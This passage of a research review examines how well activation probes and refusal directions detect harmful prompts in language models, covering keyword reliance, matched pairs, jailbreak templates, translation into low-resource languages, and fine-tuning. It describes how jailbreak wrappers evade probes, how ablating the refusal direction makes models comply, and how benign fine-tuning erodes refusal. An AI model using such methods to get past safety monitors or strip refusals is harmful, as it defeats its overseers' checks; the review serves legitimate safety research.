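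The results for single datasets don't have this problem, and they vary widely. With a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 91 percent of the prompts in AdvBench but only 43 percent of those in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. When Fomin left both out of training at once, the average detection rate fell from 71 to 45 percent, so success on each had depended partly on training with the other. The Llama probe also caught 99 percent of one set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

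### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, propose that probes learn surface cues such as the phrasing of harmful instructions and trigger words like "bomb". They trained each probe on the last token's activation, using one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98 percent on new prompts from the same two datasets, but sometimes close to zero on unfamiliar datasets. For Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions classified only 0.4 percent of AdvBench's harmful prompts as harmful.

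The same classifier wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless prompts in Dolly, which means those prompts scored higher than nearly all the harmful ones. A badly placed threshold can't explain that on its own. It may be because the classifier had partly learned to tell questions from instructions, since AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists of instructions. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUROC, so it's unclear how badly the classifier ranked the prompts overall.

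They tested their explanation in several ways:

1. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same data. Accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95 percent.
2. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts.
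3. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions. The probes now correctly passed 83 to 100 percent of them.
4. They ran the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless requests sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The false-alarm rate was 40 to 80 percent.

The second result is the strongest evidence that the probes respond to phrasing, because they still flagged most of the prompts after the harmful content was removed. The word-counting result is weaker because it shows only that the datasets are easy to tell apart by their words, not that the probes tell them apart this way. The paraphrasing result would be more convincing with a control that also paraphrased the original harmful prompts. This would show whether the probes respond to phrasing, in which case they would miss the paraphrased harmful prompts, or at least partly to meaning, in which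 case they would still flag them.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5 percent correctly in every dataset tested. The researchers conclude that models understand harm but probes don't use this understanding. However, the datasets were easy ones, such as AdvBench and Alpaca, and the comparison would be more informative if they had asked the same question about the "make a bread" prompts. Also, a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, so the answer need not be present in its activations when it reads the request alone.

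### Removing the words can remove the meaning

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes probes for malicious intent as sophisticated keyword counters. The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary prompts, but it fell below 0.10 when the prompts no longer contained the most predictive words.

Removing a word can also remove what makes a request harmful, as when "bomb" is deleted from "How do I make a bomb?" Even a perfect detector of harmful meaning should then give the prompt a low score, and its AUROC should fall to about 0.5. A fall to chance would therefore be poor evidence that the probe doesn't detect harmful meaning.

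An AUROC below 0.10 is more surprising, because the probe then ranks more than nine in ten pairs of prompts the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the two classes must still differ a lot along the probe's direction, but in the opposite sense. A keyword counter could produce this result. Suppose each malicious prompt contains three trigger words and each harmless one contains one. Deleting the trigger words only from the malicious prompts would leave them with none, and the AUROC would fall from 1.0 to 0. However, the test would then compare edited prompts with unedited ones, so any oddity introduced by the editing could also affect the ranking.

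A test is more informative when its prompts use the same words but differ in meaning. *The Illusion of Intent* tested standard probes on malicious and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary, and found further weaknesses. Training on such pairs improved the results considerably in a small pilot study.

### Harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran a larger test of this kind. Each pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless one with the same topic and a similar framing. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every prompt. Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, set a threshold meant to catch 95 percent of harmful prompts, and applied both unchanged to 70 pairs:

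| Model | AUROC, ordinary datasets | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% |

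An earlier version of the paper reported a larger fall, to between 0.59 and 0.69, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. That version used a different set of 163 pairs, so the two ranges do not estimate the same quantity.

The directions usually put the harmful prompt above its own harmless twin, even though the AUROC is poor. This can happen if the topic has a large effect on the score. Suppose a harmless prompt in pair $i$ scores $t_i + \varepsilon$ and its harmful twin scores $t_i + \delta + \varepsilon'$, where $t_i$ is the effect of the topic, $\delta$ is the effect of harm and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. If $t$ and $\varepsilon$ are normally distributed with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\nu^2$, then

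$$P(\text{pair ranked correctly}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\nu^2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2+\nu^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The topic cancels within a pair but not between pairs. Llama's figures of 0.829 and 0.701 imply that the topic accounts for about 69 percent of the variance in scores within each class. For Qwen 32B, the figure is about 46 percent. These are rough estimates from a simple model, but they suggest why no single threshold works well. A harmless question about explosives can score higher than a harmful question about tax.

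This problem did not appear on XSTest, where the directions flagged at most 1.2 percent of harmless prompts at the same thresholds, compared with 69 to 99 percent of the matched ones. A matched prompt has the same subject as a dangerous request, whereas an XSTest prompt about killing a process only shares a word with one. *False Sense of Security* reports a false-alarm rate of 40 to 80 percent on XSTest, so the rate depends heavily on how researchers train the probe and set its threshold.

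Still, the directions capture more than vocabulary. Schwarz trained two classifiers on the frequencies of words and short character strings in the same ordinary datasets. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on those datasets, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs.

The activations also contain much more information about the distinction than these directions capture. In three of the models, classifiers that Schwarz trained on the activations for matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.995 on unseen pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections of pairs. But word-based classifiers trained on the matched pairs reached about 0.95, so the pairs must still contain verbal cues. The activation classifiers may therefore have learned to recognize how the language model that drafted the pairs phrases harmful requests.

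Better training data and fitting may help even without matched pairs. Schwarz built another detector from 43 categories of harmful and harmless requests. It averaged activations over the whole request and whitened the difference in means, which gives less weight to directions along which prompts of the same class vary a lot, for example because of topic. The AUROC on the matched pairs rose to between 0.945 and 0.974. Schwarz notes that the reference data and the averaging changed along with the fitting method, so whitening may not explain all of the improvement. With thresholds set on the reference data, detectors of this general kind flagged 13 to 26 percent of the harmless prompts in the matched pairs, far fewer than before but still a lot for a system that blocks requests.

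Training on hard negatives can also make a classifier worse on other inputs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests this for injections hidden in the tool outputs that an AI agent reads. For each attack that used a formatted template, it added a clean twin to the training data, with the same tool output in the same position but no injection. False alarms on clean twins fell from 59 to 17 percent, and the AUROC for telling attacks from their twins rose from 0.92 to 0.98. In a second set of tests, false alarms fell from 39 to 6 percent, but the classifier also caught fewer plain attacks, down from 89 to 58 percent. The earlier version of Schwarz's paper found a similar problem. Classifiers trained on matched pairs flagged 80 to 100 percent of XSTest when their thresholds were low enough to catch 95 percent of the harmful prompts in the pairs.

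### Evidence before the last token

Most of these probes read only one token near the end of the prompt, and what the probe needs may not reach that token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested this with probes modelled on SafeSwitch, a defence in which a probe at the last token decides whether to switch on an extra refusal component. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then wrapped new harmful requests in jailbreak templates:

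| Prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The request is the same in both conditions, so the wrapper must have changed the activation at the last token. Making the probe larger did not reliably improve detection. The probe first reduces the activation to 64 numbers, and raising this to 1,024 increased detection by 6 points for Llama and 1 point for Mistral but lowered it by 8 points for OLMo.

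The geometry may partly explain why the probe misses some jailbreaks. The probe responds only to changes within a 64-dimensional subspace, and Doda measured the share of each direction's squared length that lies there. The share was 9 to 13 percent for the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts, but 2.4 to 3.5 percent for the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would average 1.6 percent (64/4,096). So the missed jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts mainly in ways the probe can barely detect.

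Doda then applied the same probes to every token. Token matching located the original request inside 279 of the missed jailbreaks across the three models, and the probe fired somewhere within the request in all of them. This doesn't show that the probe detected the harmful request, because it also fires on harmless text. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. A better control would measure how often the probe fires on a harmless request of the same length inside the same template.

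A detector that follows how activations change from token to token did much better. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. For a sequence $z_{1:T}$ of compressed activations, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\Big].$$

With no jailbreaks in its training data, the method caught 97 to 98 percent of the jailbreaks and flagged 6 to 15 percent of the XSTest prompts, an improvement on both measures. However, all the jailbreaks used templates and the XSTest prompts did not, so part of the score may come from detecting the templates. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

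The best token to read also depends on the dataset. In Fomin's study, reading at the end of the chat markers instead of the end of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 43 to 65 percent, but lowered it from 71 to 29 percent on a set of injections hidden in emails.

### A property that transfers better

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reported more success on unfamiliar data. Its probes detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. The researchers trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful replies. In a workshop abstract, they reported a mean AUROC above 0.91 on outside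 data.

Two choices probably helped. They removed training examples that a word-counting classifier found too easy, which reduced the reward for learning trigger words. They also compared several ways of combining tokens, and the probe that read only the last token was consistently poor. One of the best was an attention probe, which learns where to look:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\, w^\top h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top h_u)} .$$

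Here $w$ scores each token, as in an ordinary linear probe, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. A simple average over tokens did nearly as well.

High stakes may also be easier to detect than harmfulness. If a surgeon and a poisoner ask about the same dose, both questions are high-stakes, so a high-stakes probe should flag both, but a harmfulness probe has to distinguish them. Responding to the topic is therefore often correct when detecting high stakes but an error when detecting harmfulness. McKenzie and colleagues also excluded borderline cases from the test sets by removing conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes or could not rate confidently.

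Even so, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with 55 percent for the best language model prompted or fine-tuned for the task. A probe can have a good average AUROC and still detect poorly at the low false-alarm rates that many operators need. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved the probes, which means that much of what they had learned carried over.

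### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

Translating a prompt changes all its words but ideally keeps its meaning, so a direction that depended only on English trigger words should fail completely in Thai. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this for refusal in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages, computed a refusal direction from the English prompts alone, and ablated it while the model answered in each language.

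Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language and model tested. Ablating directions from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance to near or above 90 percent in the languages in which the models normally refuse. Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, and ablating the English direction raised this to 87 percent.

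The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. Part of this similarity may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the prompts. Before computing the direction in each language, they dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, so they compared languages only on harmful prompts that it seemed likely to refuse. This suits a study of how refusal works, but the result is weaker evidence about harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

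Wang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks by translation work because harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English. But weak clustering can't be the main reason that translation into Yoruba works, at least as measured by their silhouette score, which is higher when points lie closer to their own cluster than to the other one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Qwen2.5-7B also had a higher score for Yoruba than for German.

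### Detecting harm in low-resource languages

Low-resource languages are those with little text in models' training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended the same dataset to 23 languages and tested three models on it. The models refused 88 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 44 percent in low-resource ones such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer.

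A harmfulness direction found in ten high-resource languages also separated harmful from harmless prompts in other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the models rarely refused. Prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on the direction overall, so harmful ones often fell short of the level at which models refuse. Resetting the threshold with one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved detection. Adding the direction restored many refusals, although it had to be added more strongly in low-resource languages.

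Aziz and colleagues used this to build a defence that adds the direction when a classifier judges a prompt harmful and ablates it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless labelled examples per language, the defence widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in low-resource languages from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. They conclude that models usually represent the harm in these languages but fail to act on it.

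But their harmless prompts were clearly harmless. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) repeated the detection test with both easy and hard negatives. They trained a linear probe on 450 English prompts and tested it on machine translations. The easy negatives were harmless Alpaca prompts, paired with harmful ones from AdvBench. The hard negatives were safe requests from XSTest, which also contains unsafe requests with similar wording. The paper once describes these unsafe requests as safe, apparently by mistake.

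| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy negatives | Qwen2.5-7B, hard negatives | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, AUROC fell from easy to hard negatives by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. An evaluation with only easy negatives would have missed nearly all of this difference.

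Balani and Panda checked whether bad translations could explain the pattern by translating the hard prompts back into English and measuring how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but their drops on Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Tokenization could also explain the pattern, because models split some languages into many more tokens than others. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. Token counts account for roughly half of the difference between high- and low-resource languages, but Hindi and Amharic need similar numbers of tokens on Qwen and have very different drops. Nine languages are too few to determine the cause.

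The near-perfect results in high-resource languages may overstate how well the probe generalizes, because the test prompts are translations of the training prompts. A linear classifier with 3,584 inputs can fit almost any labels on 450 examples. If a Spanish prompt has nearly the same activation as its English original, the probe will give both nearly the same score, even if it has learned nothing general about harm. The cross-validated scores in English are evidence that the probe learned something general. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels would show how much of the transfer comes from matching prompts to their translations.

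Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less transfer. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful questions and wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language $\ell$, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference $r_\ell$ between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the English difference $r_{\text{en}}$ it retained:

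$$R_\ell = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}.$$

The result was below 10 percent, and often slightly negative, for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. The directions from the local versions were nearly the same as those from the literal ones, with a cosine of at least 0.95.

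A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found good separation in Amharic and Swahili in similar models. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages to get their direction and chose the layer where ablating it had the most effect, while Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone at layer 16. They also used different prompts. Running both sets of prompts through both procedures would show which difference matters.

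### Controlling refusal without telling prompts apart

The refusal direction can control refusal in a language even if it separates harmful and harmless prompts badly there. Ablation stops refusals as long as the model's decision depends on the component along that direction, whatever the component's size. Detection needs harmful prompts to have larger components than harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses when a prompt's score along the direction is above 2.5:

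| Prompts | Scores in English | Scores in Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Easy negatives | −3, −2, −1 | −5, −4, −3 |
| Hard negatives | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

Ablating the direction sets every score to 0, so the model refuses nothing in either language. The AUROC is 1.0 in both languages with easy negatives, but with hard negatives it stays at 1.0 in English and falls to 0.5 in Amharic.

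The same example shows how recalibration can look better than it is. In Amharic the model refuses only one of the three harmful prompts. Adding 2 to every score makes it refuse all three and none of the easy negatives, but it also makes the model refuse all the hard negatives. Aziz and colleagues' defence could have this problem in some languages, and testing it with hard negatives would show whether it does.

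The published results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the apparent conflicts mostly involve different languages. Wang et al. and Balani and Panda both tested Qwen2.5-7B in English, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Arabic. In these languages, ablation works in Wang et al.'s tests, and Balani and Panda's AUROC with hard negatives is at least 0.96. The large drops that Balani and Panda found are in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic, which Wang et al. did not test. The only comparable language in Wang et al.'s study is Yoruba, which Balani and Panda did not test.

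## Does a direction survive further training of the same model?

Developers start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further into a chat model or a reasoning model. The new model keeps the base model's coordinates, so an operator can apply a vector from the base model to it unchanged. In the studies so far, probes that detect harmful requests still work fairly well after further training, but the base model's refusal direction does not. Further training can change how a model produces refusals even when it doesn't change how the model represents harm.

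### One probe, two successors

Tsatsos tested whether a probe trained on a base model can be reused after further training, using four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. For each one, he trained a logistic regression probe on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words. He then ran the probe on two models trained from that base. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model, R1.

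The probe's input was the average activation over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The prompts had no chat markers, so every model in a family processed the same tokens. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and always tested the probe on a group left out of training so that it could not rely on familiar wording.

He also measured how far the "safety direction", the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts, had turned. He first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, because otherwise a few very large coordinates dominate the cosine. Without scaling, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single family, depending on the group left out.

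| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC, base probe on base | AUROC, base probe on successor | AUROC, successor's own probe | AUROC that rotation alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
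| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.94 |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In that set, the probe had to distinguish toxic requests in OR-Bench from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Each successor's own probe did better on that successor than the base model's probe did on the base model, so some of the gains probably arise because the successors separate the classes more clearly.

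The size of the rotation poorly predicted the change in AUROC. The rotation was also not specific to safety. Under distillation, most of Tsatsos's 38 control directions for unrelated labels rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length rotated further in every family.

These results do not rule out a modest loss. The confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends down to a change of −0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the training groups overlap. The results also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations had barely changed (cosines of at least 0.9998), so they could not test whether a probe still works after activations change.

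### Why a large rotation can cost so little

The class separation $d'$ is the gap between the mean scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

Suppose the activations of both classes have the same spread in every direction, and the successor's safety direction lies at an angle $\theta$ to the old probe. The gap between the class means along the old probe is then $\cos\theta$ times the gap along the successor's direction, while the spread is the same. After a 35° turn, the old probe should keep $\cos 35^\circ \approx 0.82$ of the separation measured with the successor's own probe.

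For the distilled Llama, that loss lowers the AUROC from 0.930 to about 0.89, only 0.02 below the probe's original score on the base model. When AUROC is already high, it responds little to changes in separation, so a nearly unchanged AUROC is weaker evidence of a preserved direction than it might seem.

Even so, the old probes did better than the cosine predicts on all four distilled models. They kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, compared with a predicted 82 to 86 percent. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe does not read. The shape of the clouds shows how this could work. Let $\sigma_1$ be the spread within each class along the old safety direction, and $\sigma_2$ the spread along the perpendicular direction into which training turns the clouds. If the clouds turn rigidly, the old probe sees both a smaller gap and a different spread, and the share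 of separation it keeps is

$$\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{\cos^2\theta + (\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2\sin^2\theta}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2\tan^2\theta}} .$$

For a 35° turn, the share is 0.58 when $\sigma_2$ is twice $\sigma_1$, 0.82 when the two spreads are equal, 0.94 when $\sigma_2$ is half of $\sigma_1$, and nearly 1 when $\sigma_2$ is close to zero. In the last case, prompts barely vary along the new direction, so the turn shrinks the gap and the spread by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

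The same result could occur if the clouds otherwise stay in place while their centres move apart along a noisy new direction. The old probe would then lose nothing, and the successor's own probe would gain little from the extra difference. The measurements can't distinguish this from a rigid turn. The pattern is also tentative, because it rests on four distilled models with wide error margins, and in the chat models the share kept was sometimes above the cosine and sometimes below it.

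### What the surviving probe detects

A probe can carry over to an updated model and still be a poor detector. On XSTest, the base models' probes clearly beat the best classifier that used only the prompt's text (AUROC 0.728). On the OR-Bench prompts, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes scored from 0.669 for Llama to 0.840 for the largest Qwen. Part of what carries over is therefore probably a response to surface cues. Probes also have this weakness when the model isn't updated.

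At the default threshold, an estimated 50 percent probability of "unsafe", the base models' probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic requests and at most 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions. When Tsatsos applied the same probes and threshold to the distilled models, false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 29–42 percent to 38–68 percent. The AUROC on these prompts changed by at most 0.042, so most of the increase probably comes from a shift in the scores rather than a worse ranking.

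Thresholds also failed to transfer between datasets. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic requests in OR-Bench, because those requests received lower scores.

### The base model's refusal direction barely works in the chat model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran a similar test on refusal. They computed refusal directions in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, in Meta's chat version, and in Tulu 3 SFT, a separate fine-tune of the same base model. They then used each direction to intervene on Meta's chat model:

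| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The direction from Tulu, which was trained from the same base model as the chat model, worked much better than the direction from the base model itself. Two teams that train the same base model to refuse may therefore arrive at similar directions, even though the base model's own direction is different.

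In the same family, a direction that separates true from false statements does transfer from the base model to the chat model, so the failure does not reflect a general mismatch between the two models' activations. Du and colleagues found that when classifying statements in the chat model, the base model's probes differed in accuracy from the chat model's own by less than 4 percentage points. Adding the base model's truthfulness direction also flipped the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding the chat model's own direction.

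One reason for the difference may be that the base model rarely refuses. It declined only 21 percent of harmful requests, and ablating its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17 percent. With so little refusal to control, the usual test for choosing a layer and token may also have chosen poorly. The usual method doesn't find the chat model's refusal direction in the base model, but something in the base model may still correspond to it.

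### The training method changes the refusal direction

Chat models can also differ from each other depending on how developers teach them to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers;
- supervised fine-tuning in which written reasoning about whether the request is safe comes before the answer;
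- ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO trains on pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Some of its effects may therefore come from the data rather than the training method.

In all three models, every training method changed the refusal direction, and each method produced a different one. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Gemma, the cosine between the plain fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from about 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late ones. Re-estimating each direction from resampled prompts gave cosines above 0.9 in Gemma and Llama, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between directions in those models. In the trained versions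 of Qwen, resampling alone lowered the cosine to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers, so moderate differences in those layers are harder to interpret.

The direction may differ after reasoning training because it is read just before the reply, when the model may not yet have computed whether to refuse. In Gemma and Qwen, this training taught the model to start every reply with a block of reasoning, whether or not the request was harmful. At that point the model is about to write the marker that opens the reasoning, so the direction would reflect less of the refusal decision. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's reasoning-trained version often refused plainly harmful requests without visible reasoning, and its direction also differed.

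The training methods also changed which parts of the network mattered most for refusal. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning, while the MLP step of a late layer had the largest effect after reasoning-based training. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP steps.

The effect of steering along each model's own refusal direction varied widely between models. Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma toward refusal at the layers where the direction was strongest relative to the activations. This lowered the jailbreak success rate from 36 to 17 percent in the model given reasoning-based training, but only from 43 to 35 percent in the one given plain fine-tuning. Steering at the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal worked less well in both models. Few jailbreaks worked on Gemma trained with ORPO, but it refused 32 percent of XSTest's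 harmless prompts. Steering it away from refusal lowered this to 20 percent and raised jailbreak success only from 3.2 to 4.0 percent.

The same intervention badly damaged the other two models. In Qwen after plain fine-tuning, it cut jailbreak success from 33 to 6 percent but also cut accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 59 to 30 percent. In Llama, steering at half the strength reduced MMLU accuracy to between 0 and 4 percent after every training method, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between safety and general ability in Llama. The scale of Llama's activations could also contribute. Each steering result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

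### Why harmfulness can outlast refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness shows at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the last chat marker after it. This helps explain why harmfulness probes still work when refusal changes. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured what further training does at each of these tokens in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

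They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 1,600 everyday instructions from Alpaca explained how to rob a bank, while a version trained on the same number of school maths problems still refused.

Cao and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. The table gives the median separation $d'$ as a share of the original model's:

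| Fine-tuned versions | Last token of the request | Last chat marker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. At the last chat marker, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts shrank more in versions whose compliance rose more (rank correlation −0.87). Individual requests showed the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's harmless prompts average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, harmful requests that weakened models answered fell to 0.39 at the last marker, while those they refused fell to 0.62. The answered requests were still at 0.95 at the end of the request.

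A likely explanation is that models learn to recognise harm before anyone trains them to refuse. Tsatsos's probes, for example, already work in base models. Fine-tuning then adjusts the reply, and the model computes the reply's first word at the last chat marker. Training can make a model comply more just by weakening the harm signal's effect on that word. If the push towards refusal is $g$ times the harm signal, lowering $g$ from 1 to 0.4 can stop the refusals while the signal stays the same.

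This also helps reconcile Tsatsos's results with the studies of refusal. His prompts had no chat markers, so his probes were applied at the end of the request, where Cao and colleagues found the most stability. Du and colleagues chose their directions for their effect on refusal, and that effect is what further training changes.

Probes at the two tokens also make different errors. On new datasets, Cao and colleagues' probes at the last marker flagged 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests, but also 47 to 83 percent of OR-Bench's prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, and which chat models tend to refuse. Probes at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6 percent of those harmless prompts but missed about half or more of the harmful requests. So even the more durable signal needs a new threshold on unfamiliar prompts.

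Several findings weaken the contrast between the tokens but do not remove it. On harmful and ordinary requests from other sources, the probes at the end of the request kept a median of 84 percent of their separation in the weakened models, so their near-perfect stability depends partly on the original datasets. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation at the last marker. Newly trained probes at that marker recovered 67 percent of the original separation, compared with 38 percent for the old ones, so some of the information had moved to another direction instead of disappearing. Cao and colleagues ran no interventions, so the change at the last marker may accompany weaker refusal without causing it.

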